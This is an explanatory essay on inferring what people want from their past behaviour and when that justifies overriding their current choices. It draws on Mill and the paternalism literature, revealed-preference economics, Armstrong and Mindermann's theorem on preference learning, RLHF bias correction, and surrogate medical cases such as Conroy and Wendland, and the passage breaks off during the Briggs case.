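# Inferring what a person wants from their past conduct, and when that justifies overriding a current choice

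## What it means to infer a preference and to override a choice

People often judge what someone wants from how that person has lived. A daughter tells a surgeon that her unconscious father would hate to live on machines. A woman hides a drunk friend's car keys because she knows how careful he is when sober. Sometimes, as with the father, the person can't express a choice, and others have to infer one. When people instead act against what someone is saying or doing at that moment, they need a justification as well as a good guess. Philosophers, judges, doctors and economists have all worked on parts of this problem, much of it under the name of paternalism, and designers of software that predicts what its users want now face a version of it.

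The usual starting point is an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill holds that anyone may seize the man and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". He explains that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

Mill makes two claims here. The first is that the man wants to stay out of the water, even though he is heading for it. The second is that the passer-by may seize him because he wants this. The two claims are hard to tell apart in this example because almost everybody wants to avoid falling through a bridge, the man has no chance to say otherwise, and it all happens in seconds.

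Mill's passer-by also knows nothing about this particular man and relies on a fact about people in general. Suppose instead that a neighbour has watched the man take the long way round by the stone bridge every day for twenty years, and now sees him read the warning sign, nod, and walk out onto the planks. The neighbour has far better evidence about the man than the passer-by had, but a much weaker case for grabbing him, because the man has read the warning.

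It helps to ask separately what the person wanted before, what they want now, and what others may do about it. Twenty years of detours are good evidence of what the man used to want, but they are evidence of what he wants today only if we assume he has not changed. To justify holding him, we also need a principle about when people may interfere with one another.

### Choices and preferences

A current choice is what a person now says, does or refuses, whatever else they may want. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and a given choice may not reflect it. In Mill's example, a man steps onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. That step is his current choice, but he prefers staying on dry land to falling into the river.

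A settled preference persists across a person's moods and circumstances and fits their other aims, as the wish to see one's children grow up usually does. In *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi makes a related distinction based on how central a desire is to someone's plan of life. He imagines wanting a salmon salad for lunch, which he won't be able to afford if he buys his usual morning coffee. Someone who knew this could steal his wallet and return it just before noon so that he could buy the salad. The thief would be right about what Cholbi wants, but Cholbi thinks nobody should do this, because the salad is too peripheral to his life, unlike his desire to live until retirement age.

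Other people cannot observe a person's preferences directly, so they rely on evidence. A revealed preference is one they infer from the person's choices. For example, a neighbour sees a man take a daily detour to avoid a bridge and concludes that he values safety more than a quicker walk. A stated preference is one the person reports, as when the man says he would never set foot on the bridge.

Mill comes close to the idea of revealed preference later in the same chapter of *On Liberty*, where he calls a person's voluntary choice evidence that the thing chosen is "desirable, or at the least endurable, to him". Someone who stays in a job for thirty years, for example, may love it or only put up with it. Mill makes the remark while explaining why nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, and he adds that a person's staying in a situation supports a presumption that it suits him only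 if he stays voluntarily. A slave cannot leave, so his staying supports no such presumption.

### Override and paternalism

To override someone is to act against their current choice by forcing them, refusing them, delaying them or restricting their options. The passer-by who seizes the walker overrides him, and so does a pharmacist who makes a customer wait a day for a drug she wants now. The motive can be anything, so police who clear a bridge to protect people in boats underneath also override the people on it.

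Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever interferes does so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. An example is a state making motorcyclists wear helmets for their own protection. The first condition can be hard to apply. Dworkin is unsure, for instance, whether a wife limits her husband's liberty when she hides her own sleeping pills because he may be suicidal.

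A person can want something done for him without having consented to it. Daniel Groll (2012) gives an example in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*. Ernest is deep in debt, and his friend Sabina pays the debt down without considering whether he would want her to. He desperately wants her to but has not yet asked. Although Sabina does what Ernest wants, she does not defer to him. Groll holds that she shows a paternalistic attitude because Ernest's will played no part in her decision.

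Ramzi Mabsout (2021), in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalist*, reports the philosopher Danny Scoccia's view that seizing the man at Mill's unsafe bridge is not paternalism, because a paternalist must override or ignore a person's goals and this man does not want to fall into the river. If lack of consent is enough to make an act paternalistic, then seizing him is paternalism, because he has not agreed to it. The disagreement is partly about a word, but Scoccia's usage carries a practical risk. People easily feel sure of what someone really wants, and they can then tell themselves that they are only helping.

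Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not sufficiently voluntary, a threshold that the philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out in detail. Hard paternalism interferes with voluntary choices as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the difference with a man about to cross a dangerous bridge who speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, and would let go if he knew and wanted to die. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to keep hold of him even then. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put the contrast in terms of knowledge, distinguishing interference by someone who doesn't know the person's preference from interference by someone who knows they are acting against it.

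Economists, as Mabsout explains, call paternalism "soft" when the chooser can ignore the measure with little or no effort or expense, as with a warning label or automatic enrolment in a pension. Dragging a delirious patient back to bed is therefore soft paternalism to a philosopher but not to an economist.

Paternalists also differ over which kinds of mistake justify overriding a choice. Dworkin imagines someone about to jump from a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. A "weak" paternalist would restrain him, because he is wrong about a fact and the jump will defeat his own ends. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a "strong" paternalist, who is willing to correct people's values, would stop him. The same reasoning lets a weak paternalist force a seatbelt on anyone who "really prefers safety to convenience". The weak paternalist therefore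 has to know what someone really prefers, and the obvious place to look is how they have lived so far.

### Decision-making capacity

Courts and doctors need something they can test in practice, so they assess decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people are unable to decide for themselves if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision (Antal Szerletics, *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*). The dominant American model has four criteria: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and communicating a choice (*The ability to value*, 2025). Many Western jurisdictions legally presume that adults can make their own medical decisions (Hawkins and Charland, *Decision-Making Capacity*, 2008),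 so the burden of proof falls on whoever doubts a person's capacity.

Two patients in Groll show the difference that capacity makes. Bob has had a stroke and will not get enough nutrition to survive without surgery to place a feeding tube. He understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits large, but decides that the operation is not worth it and refuses. Carl needs the same tube and refuses just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, does not adequately understand the risks and benefits, and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. Unlike Bob, Carl lacks the capacity to make this decision, though he may well have it for others.

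A person can have capacity and still lack knowledge, as when Mill's walker is of sound mind but doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. A foolish choice doesn't prove incapacity either. But critics of the American model complain, in the words of *The ability to value*, that it is "too cognitive" and ignores the role of emotions and values. That is a serious gap for a family who say "this isn't like him", since a person can understand and weigh everything and still choose out of character.

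### The past as evidence and the past as authority

Nir Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, describes a case of this sort. Mr. R., who is forty-two, falls from a horse and breaks his neck. He is paralysed from the neck down and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with full capacity, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier he had thought about this kind of accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death over life, no matter what his physical condition. An intern believes the team should refuse his request, because he is not thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by.

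The intern may be treating the old statement as evidence. A man who considered the matter in advance and felt so strongly probably still wants to live, and his request probably comes from shock. Or she may be giving the statement authority, so that his decision from two years ago stands even if he no longer wants what he wanted then. Ben-Moshe's account draws on both ideas. He treats earlier judgments as evidence of a "true self", a fairly stable and coherent core of values, and then measures the current judgment against that self.

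The doctors should act differently depending on which reading is right. If the old statement is evidence, they should talk to Mr. R. over the following weeks, and if he still wants the same thing once the shock has passed, they have better evidence than a conversation from two years ago. If the statement has authority, they remain bound by it whatever he says in those talks.

Groll explains the underlying difference by comparing claims with orders. Your making a claim gives me no reason to believe it if I know it is false, but your order may give me a reason to follow it even if I know that doing so will do no good, because the order was yours to give. Bob's refusal works like an order. His doctor may try to change his mind, but she may not weigh his refusal against her estimate of his good. Carl's surrogate weighs his refusal in deciding what is good for him. It can count heavily, since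 forcing surgery on a resisting patient may do more harm than the surgery does good, and she may end up doing what he says. She would do so because it is good for him, not because the decision is his.

Groll draws this distinction mainly for what patients want now, but it also fits what they did and said in the past. A lifetime of avoiding doctors is evidence of what a patient would want, and it loses force once there is reason to think he has changed. A formal advance refusal of treatment is much more like an order. Under guidance from Care England, which represents care providers, people deciding for someone without capacity must give as much weight as they can to that person's present and past wishes. They must also check for a valid advance decision covering the treatment, because if there is one the person "has already made their decision". Groll agrees that a surrogate would be bound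 by demands Carl had made while competent. He leaves aside what to do when a patient's earlier and current wishes conflict after a severe decline.

Past conduct can be good evidence of what a person wants without having authority over their current choice. If it correctly predicts what they want today, nobody needs to appeal to its authority. That appeal matters when the person has changed and someone thinks the old preference should still prevail. A long and consistent record cannot establish that it should. For example, a man who ate meat for fifty years before becoming vegetarian did not, by eating it, decide that others should feed him meat after he changed.

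Cholbi accepts a person's past as evidence of what they want now, but denies that it has authority over their current choices. He grants that when someone's idea of a good life differs sharply from the one they recently held, outsiders will have trouble telling what it now is, and so whether the person is acting against it. But he holds that nobody may interfere in order to "revive a past self", and that interference must be justifiable to the person subjected to it. The hard case for this view is an advance decision made by someone who now seems to want the opposite.

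Correctly inferring what someone wants now doesn't settle whether it is permissible to override their choice. Suppose Bob's doctor knows him well, and is right that he badly wants to meet his first grandchild and that the tube would let him do so. On Groll's account, she still isn't permitted to operate.

### Where Mill would only warn

Mill did not want the bridge example to justify much interference. In the next sentence of *On Liberty*, he says that when harm is not certain and there is "only a danger of mischief", no one but the person himself can judge whether his motive is good enough to run the risk. Mill thinks others ought to warn him and then leave him free to go.

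This limit follows from the same reasoning as the permission. If the bridge is sure to collapse, a stranger can infer what the man would want done from the fact that he does not want to fall in. If the chance of collapse is one in fifty, that fact is not enough, because the stranger does not know what the man would risk drowning for. The man may have a sick child on the far bank, and may rank crossing at that risk well above staying put. Mill reasons in a similar way about the sale of poisons. He accepts a warning label, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the stuff is poisonous. He rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because it would always be expensive, and sometimes impossible, for people with legitimate uses to get one.

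The passage does not cover a man who knows that the bridge is certain to fall and walks on anyway. Mabsout reports that Feinberg reads Mill as requiring others to let an adult with full mental capacities go if he insists after a warning. This reading fits Mill's general outlook. Mill justifies seizing the man on the ground that he does not desire to fall into the river, which may no longer be true of a man who insists on crossing.

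Mill makes an exception for children, the delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that keeps him from fully using his powers of reflection. Others may stop these people even when harm is possible but not certain. Mabsout cites work by Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein on how sexually aroused people take risks they would otherwise refuse, and argues that Mill would have approved of restricting liberty in such moments. If so, the exception would also seem to cover people whose preferences reverse as the moment of choice approaches. Economists call this time inconsistency, and it affects nearly everybody at some time.

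Szerletics points out that voluntariness and capacity come in degrees, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. He also notes that Mill feared how people would use the power to declare someone unfit to manage his own affairs. In such proceedings, Mill wrote, "all the minute details of his daily life are pried into", and anything that looks unusual is presented to the jury as evidence of insanity. Relatives who wanted a man's property could use his past to take away his choices without showing anything about what he preferred.

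## How behaviour is turned into a preference

The neighbour who watched a man take the long way round by the stone bridge for twenty years concluded that he values safety above a quicker walk. The detours support that conclusion only if her three assumptions are right. She assumed that the plank bridge was open all that time, since nobody can turn down a closed bridge, and that he believed the planks were unsafe. She also assumed a decision rule, which connects what people want and believe with what they do. In this case, the rule was that a person takes whichever available option he likes best.

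If a man who has used the stone bridge for twenty years thought the other bridge equally sound, his habit suggests that he likes the view from the stone one. But it suggests very little about his preferences if he was following the road his father took and never considered another. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the general point that an analyst can infer what travellers value only relative to the options and information they had, the way one choice leads to the next, and the random influences the analyst assumes.

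### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed that a theory of consumers could start from their purchases, without guesses about what goes on in their heads. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals a preference for A over B. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she then never buy B when she could afford A.

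Suppose she has £10 a week. Basket A holds two loaves and four cheeses, and basket B holds four loaves and two cheeses. In the first week a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, so A costs £10 and B costs £8, and she buys A. In the second week the prices swap, so B costs £10 and A costs £8. If she now buys B, she violates the axiom. If bread had instead stayed at £1 and cheese had risen to £3, B would have cost £10 and A £14. Buying B would not have violated the axiom then, because she could not have afforded A.

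A violation shows that her choices in the two weeks can't both be explained by a single fixed ranking and the rule that she always takes her favourite affordable basket. It doesn't show that she is irrational, since she may have had visitors in the second week or stopped liking cheese. She may also have no ranking of the two baskets. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out, people choosing between options they cannot compare may pick x over y on one occasion and y over x on another.

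Obeying the axiom doesn't prove much either. A shopper who never buys cheese because she wrongly believes it makes her ill can still make consistent choices.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a cautious way to treat reversals, which Thoma (2021) defends in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If a cafeteria customer never takes liquorice, wherever the staff put it, they conclude that she prefers the other snacks. If she takes chocolate on some days and bananas on others, depending on which is nearer, they leave that pair unranked. Their rule avoids inventing preferences, but it doesn't help in the cases families argue about, where someone's past choices conflict.

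### The probabilistic choice formula

Most people choose a little inconsistently even between things they know well. Researchers therefore often assume that people tend to choose what they prefer, and write the chance of choosing option a as

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on offer. Here u(a), the utility of a, is a number for how much the person values it, and λ measures how reliably choice follows preference. When λ is zero, every option is equally likely. When λ is very large, the person almost always takes the best one. When λ is negative, she tends to take what she likes less.

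*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces this formula through two fields that arrived at it separately. In economics, Daniel McFadden used it for single choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. In machine learning, it underlies much of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

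Take a woman who chooses tea over coffee on eight mornings out of ten. Dividing the chance of tea by the chance of coffee cancels the sum and leaves

P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp(λ(u_tea − u_coffee)).

The left side is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so λ(u_tea − u_coffee) = ln 4, about 1.39. If λ is 1, she values tea 1.39 units above coffee. If λ is 2, the gap is 0.69. If λ is −1, the gap is −1.39, so she prefers coffee but usually chooses tea.

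Ten mornings is a small sample. Someone with no preference would pick tea on eight or more of them about one time in eighteen. A thousand mornings would settle the ratio, but they would still determine only the product of λ and the gap between the two utilities. Her choices also can't show whether she loves both drinks or can barely stand them, because adding the same amount to both utilities would leave those choices unchanged.

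None of this matters much for prediction. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But the distinction matters a good deal to someone deciding what to do for the woman, because a small gap means that a cup of coffee would hardly bother her, while a negative λ means that bringing her coffee every day would be kind.

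Researchers also disagree about why she chose coffee twice. Economists assume that passing influences, such as a headache, made coffee the better choice on those days, and that she knew about them but the observer didn't. An early machine learning method treats the two choices as errors. Both approaches use a similar formula for her choices, but only the second gives anyone a reason to override her when she chooses coffee.

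### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the case of λ = −1 belongs to a much wider problem, even though hardly anyone reliably picks what they like least. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into conduct and contains all the person's rationality, bias and confusion. The person's policy π is what he would do in every situation, so p(R) = π.

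Suppose an observer knows the person's policy, π, perfectly. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Any conduct is therefore compatible with any set of wants.

A man who always picks tea may like tea and choose what he likes, like coffee and always choose wrongly, or want nothing and pick tea mechanically. Watching him in new situations can't show which is true, because the observer can make each explanation fit everything he would ever do. New situations can help if the observer assumes how he decides. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, under such an assumption, observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant.

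Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show how the same action can serve opposite goals. Alice holds two kings, which with the shared cards give her a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob rather than the money, think from his manner that he holds the tens, and call so that he can enjoy a big win. In practice, people would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works, but only because people already assume a great deal about how others think.

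Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the coffee lover who always chooses wrongly, however contrived that explanation seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They take any planner and reward function, reverse the sign of the rewards, and have the planner reverse it back before acting. The conduct is identical and the program is only a few symbols longer, so an observer who prefers short programs still can't tell whether a man wants to live well and mostly succeeds, or wants to live badly and mostly fails.

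Empty explanations of a person's conduct, such as "he does all this and wants nothing" or "in every situation he wants to do exactly what he does", are also short. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the conduct, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of it. These two add almost nothing to that description.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than these. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what they will pay for wine less. They offer this only as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. If brains work by something like wanting and planning, the shortest program for a person's conduct might already contain the sensible division between the two. Even then, the version with the signs reversed would be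 about as short.

This result does not rule out knowing what other people want. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, complains that readers tend to dismiss it as irrelevant or exaggerate it into radical scepticism. People judge one another's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone.

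This result points to a risk in overriding a person's choice on the basis of their past conduct. A son who is certain that his father wants treatment can attribute every refusal to confusion, and then no refusal will ever count as evidence against his belief. He needs a reason other than the refusal itself to think his father is confused.

### What extra assumptions and evidence can do

Assuming that λ is positive is enough to recover the direction of the tea drinker's preference, but finding its size requires a further assumption about how reliable she is. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that inferred beliefs instead of preferences. The researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, then used where they aimed to infer what they believed about their chances. Without that assumption, different combinations of wants and beliefs could have explained the same serves.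 *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the same difficulty for beliefs, since an agent's behaviour only partly reveals what it believes about the world.

An observer who assumes more about how a person chooses can infer more about what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. Suppose an observer assumes only that she learns, so that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The paper proves that the observer can then find her favourite, but can't in general find how much she values everything else. An observer who assumes that she follows the probabilistic formula, with steadily improving estimates of what she likes, can recover those values too.

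No one knows how many assumptions would be enough for people in general. Armstrong describes a hopeful possibility, in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let a program understand psychology papers and novels and learn the rest from them. He also describes a gloomier one, in which biases and preferences share so many brain processes that a few examples don't carry over to new cases. For instance, the moral concern with purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust.

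Armstrong points out that the theorem still applies if we ask people what they want, because talking is also behaviour. A dishonest politician's speeches, for example, fit the hypothesis that he says whatever serves his ends. Listeners deal with this by assuming that most people mostly mean what they say, which is another normative assumption, but a fairly safe one.

With that assumption, speech helps a lot. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a driver nudges the wheel of a semi-autonomous car near roadworks. She might want to change lanes or avoid the cones, and saying "Stay far from the cones!" makes clear which. A language model works out what the remark refers to, and the system combines it with the nudge. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this cut errors in the inferred preferences by over 70% compared with using nudges alone or cruder combinations. *Masked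 IRL* (2025) reports that combining instructions with demonstrations took up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier language-based methods. These are good results for working out which sensible thing a person wants, but they don't test whether the person is sensible, and QuickLAP assumes the probabilistic formula.

Sammy Martin, a commenter on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since people often give the future more weight in what they say than in how they act. Bias may explain a difference between the two, but somebody still has to decide whether the action or the approval is biased.

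Other researchers write particular biases into the decision rule, such as the time inconsistency that makes people reverse their plans at the last moment. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) take a more general approach in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Developers often train chatbots on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and usually treat every judgment as equally reliable by fixing λ at 1. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each judgment was to reflect a known bias, and lowered λ for the suspect ones.

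They tested this on questions designed to provoke errors, using simulated judgments, three in four of which favoured the biased answer. A model trained with λ fixed at 1 answered correctly 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when λ was adjusted and 42.4% for a model with no such training. The gain depended heavily on the language model that did the judging. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for types of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed where it did little better than chance. For some biases its judgments were backwards, so the researchers used twenty labelled examples of each bias to decide when to reverse them. Those labels are normative assumptions, and they serve the same purpose as choosing the sign of λ for the tea drinker.

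Horter and colleagues concede that reinterpreting what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but reply that they do it only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good reply for a probability puzzle, which has a right answer regardless of what anyone wants, but a much weaker one for someone's choice of job or medical treatment, which has no such answer.

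The economist Robert Sugden's deeper objection is that looking for true preferences underneath biased choices presupposes a rational agent inside each person, with a layer of psychology that distorts what the agent wants. Thoma agrees that people who break the axioms of rational choice are often not acting against any better judgment they hold. Defining a person's true preference instead as what she would want if fully informed may produce a preference that is no longer hers. Thoma imagines that if she knew everything publicly available, she would have no wish to read and learn, which doesn't show whether she wants to read now.

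### Where everyday inferences go wrong

Families and friends rarely write down a formula, but they rely on the same assumptions. They often overlook how few options someone had. A care-home resident who eats fish every Friday may love fish, or the kitchen may serve nothing else that day. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a choice is compared only with what the person could have had instead, which avoids this mistake. But observers often know what someone did and not what other options they had.

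False beliefs also mislead observers. Thoma describes a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over the mince pies in a cafeteria and takes an inferior sweet because she doesn't know that mince pies contain no meat. Bernheim and Rangel would discard her choice as a mistake. This is safe only because they have good evidence, independent of the choice, that she likes sweet things and is wrong about the pies; without it, an observer who discarded her choice would merely be disagreeing with her.

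Habit can make a preference look stronger than it is. A man who has bought the same newspaper every day for thirty years seems to have chosen it some ten thousand times. But if he stopped thinking about it after the first month, his purchases are much weaker evidence than ten thousand deliberate choices would be. His response when the shop runs out is more informative, because he then has to decide whether the paper is worth a walk to another shop. Still, habit doesn't prove indifference. Someone who phones her mother every Sunday without deliberating may care more about those calls than about most things she deliberates over.

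Social pressure changes what the options are. A man whose colleagues tease anyone who doesn't drink is choosing between beer and water with teasing. He can consistently prefer water to beer and still order beer to avoid being teased. What a person chooses when alone sometimes shows his real preference, but a father who smokes only when his children are out of sight may care more about how he behaves in front of them than about what he does in private.

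The hardest cases are adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster used Aesop's fox as his model, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have long been deprived may learn to want very little. A government that measured their welfare by whether their desires were satisfied would conclude that they were doing well.

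Suppose a village has no school for girls. A girl there can't attend one, so her absence doesn't show whether she wants to go. But if she has come to believe that school is not for people like her, she may stay away even after one opens. An observer who then infers that she prefers to stay at home may be correct, and the dispute is about how much weight that preference deserves.

Those who would discount a preference formed under deprivation say that it exists only because of the deprivation, and that relying on it uses the effect of an injustice to excuse the injustice. But circumstances shape everybody's preferences, and a person who likes tea because she grew up among tea drinkers still likes tea. A runner who takes up chess after a bad injury, and comes to love it, has adapted to a loss without being deceived about anything. Discounting deprived people's preferences also gives the least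 say to those with the fewest options.

Without settling this, a teacher can keep a place open, explain what the school offers, and let the girl see her friends go. If she enrols, her earlier absence was a poor guide to what she would want given the chance. If she is still staying away after a year, lack of opportunity no longer explains her absence, but nobody can tell from it what she would have wanted had she grown up with a school.

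## Deciding for patients who cannot speak

The family of an unconscious patient cannot find out what he wants by offering him an option and seeing whether he takes it. He is making no current choice that they could override, so they have to infer what he would want from what he said and did before. Families and doctors often face this problem. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack decision-making capacity when someone has to make a key decision about their treatment.

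### Substituted judgment and best interests

Substituted judgment means deciding for a patient without capacity as that patient would have decided. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate (the person deciding for the patient) instead chooses what would benefit the patient most. Suppose doctors can treat a singer's throat cancer with surgery, or with radiotherapy that is slightly less likely to cure her but will spare her voice. Her surrogate may think almost anyone would be better off with the surgery. But if the singer gave up a well-paid career to sing, substituted judgment probably means choosing the radiotherapy.

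Funer and Hempeler set out a widely accepted order for applying these standards. Surrogates first follow any treatment preferences the patient expressed while she had capacity, ideally in an advance directive, a document that people write for this purpose. If she expressed none, they use her values, past choices and remarks on related subjects to infer what she would presumably want. They turn to best interests only if she never had capacity, or if nobody knows what she wanted or valued.

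In practice the first two steps overlap. Many people never write a directive, and those who do often write one too vague for the decision at hand. If the singer once said after a concert that she would rather die than stop singing, her husband may take that as an instruction while her surgeon takes it as a figure of speech.

Under England's Mental Capacity Act, by contrast, the question is always what is in the patient's best interests, and the patient's past wishes, feelings, beliefs and values are part of the answer. They carry great weight but do not automatically decide the outcome. In the Court of Protection case *Briggs v The Walton Centre NHS Trust & Another* (2016), Mr Justice Charles gave the example of a man with a history of damaging investments. A court may accept that he would make another one if he could, and still decline to make it for him.

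### Conroy's three tests

Claire Conroy was eighty-four and lived in a nursing home in New Jersey. She had severe dementia, could not speak or leave her bed, and took her food through a tube in her nose. She sometimes smiled when someone combed her hair. Her nephew, who was her guardian, asked the courts for permission to remove the tube. Earlier, when surgeons wanted to amputate her gangrenous leg to save her life, he had refused. He was confident she would not have wanted the operation, and she survived without it.

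In *Matter of Conroy* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court set out three tests for patients like Claire Conroy. Under the subjective test, a surrogate may refuse treatment if it is clear that the patient would have refused it in the circumstances. The limited-objective test requires only "some trustworthy evidence" that she would have refused, but the pain and suffering of her life with the treatment must also markedly outweigh any pleasure or satisfaction she can still get from life. The objective test requires no evidence of her wishes, but she must be in so much pain that prolonging her life would be inhumane.

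Evidence of suffering can therefore make up for weak evidence of what the patient wanted. A comfortable patient can meet only the subjective test, which is demanding. Conroy had scorned medicine all her life and refused to go into hospital, but the court did not find this clear enough. That seems right, because people avoid hospitals when they fear them, distrust doctors or think they aren't ill, and only some of those reasons would lead someone to refuse food through a tube.

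Two years later, in *Matter of Peter by Johanning* (1987), the same court found clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes. Hilda Peter, a sixty-five-year-old hospital secretary, was in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but with no awareness, and doctors thought she might survive for decades. She had signed a document giving her close friend Eberhard Johanning full authority over her medical care. He said she had told him to refuse life-sustaining treatment in a situation like this, and nine other reliable accounts of her remarks supported him. The court accepted this evidence, though it would have preferred a document that mentioned life-sustaining treatment. It also ruled that the two tests based on pain do not apply to vegetative patients, who experience neither the burdens nor the benefits that those tests compare.

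### What Robert Wendland had said

In September 1993 Robert Wendland, who had been drinking, rolled his truck at high speed. He was in a coma for several months and woke with severe brain damage. By the summer of 1995 he could catch a ball, steer an electric wheelchair with help and pick out a block of a given colour from four. He could not speak, and he depended on a feeding tube.

Robert's wife Rose agreed three times to surgery to replace a dislodged tube. The fourth time she refused, because she, her daughters and Robert's brother Michael all believed Robert would not have wanted it. The hospital's ethics committee supported her unanimously, but its twenty members had not spoken to Robert's mother or sister. When the two women learned of the decision, apparently from an anonymous phone call, they went to court to stop it.

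Rose's case rested mainly on two conversations. In the first, while her father was dying on a respirator, Robert told her that he "would never want to live like that" and would not want his children to see him that way. Under cross-examination, Rose agreed that he had been talking about living "like a vegetable" or in a coma.

The second came after her father's death, when Robert had begun to drink heavily. Michael warned him that he would end up killing someone or lying in a hospital bed like a vegetable. Rose remembered Robert replying, "Just let me go. Leave me alone." Michael remembered, "Don't let them do that to me." Robert's daughter Katie gave a much fuller account, in which he said he would not want to live if he could not provide for his family, enjoy the outdoors, feed himself, talk or communicate.

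The trial judge found that this was not clear and convincing evidence that Robert would want to die. In California, clear and convincing evidence must leave no substantial doubt. The California Supreme Court agreed with the judge in *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001). Robert had made one set of remarks while apparently recovering from a night's drinking, and the other around the death of a man he was very close to. Neither described his eventual condition, because he had spoken of vegetables and comas, but he was conscious. The trial judge wanted "more explicit direction" before letting anyone end the life of a conscious man.

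Katie's account is the difficulty for this reasoning because it closely fits her father's condition. He could no longer talk, feed himself or support anyone. A judge might still distrust her account, since the other two people who described the conversation gave much shorter accounts of it. But the trial judge summed up both conversations as a wish not to live like a "vegetable", which leaves out most of what Katie reported.

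The court also considered what Robert could still express. In 1997 his doctor questioned him using a device with buttons for "yes" and "no". He answered most of the simple test questions correctly, such as whether he was sitting up. He then indicated that he was in pain, wanted no more therapy and wanted people to leave him alone. When the doctor asked whether he wanted to die, he gave no answer. The court found this "difficult to ignore", but it is weak evidence. Robert may have wanted to live, may not have wanted to answer, or may not have understood, and the doctor acknowledged that he could not check.

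The justices were strict because letting surrogates act on informal remarks with weaker proof would endanger patients whose relatives had misunderstood them, even though it would help those whose relatives had understood them correctly. They applied the same standard to Rose's second argument, that stopping the feeding was in Robert's best interest, and found that she had offered little beyond her own view of his quality of life. Their ruling, which came after Robert had died, covers only conscious patients who have left no formal instructions and appointed nobody to decide for them.

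### Why the judge in Briggs was sure

Paul Briggs, an English police officer, suffered severe brain damage when he was hit while riding his motorcycle to work in July 2015. He was left in a minimally conscious state, in which a patient shows only slight, inconsistent awareness. His doctors wanted to move him to a rehabilitation unit for six months. His wife Lindsey wanted him to go to a hospice, where staff would stop tube-feeding him and keep him comfortable until he died.

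The lawyers on both sides agreed that, at best, Briggs would be happy and able to choose which T-shirt to wear. In that case he would still never regain the capacity for complex decisions, and he would stay severely disabled and need care around the clock. He would probably not be depressed, because he would not remember his earlier life or what he had once wanted.

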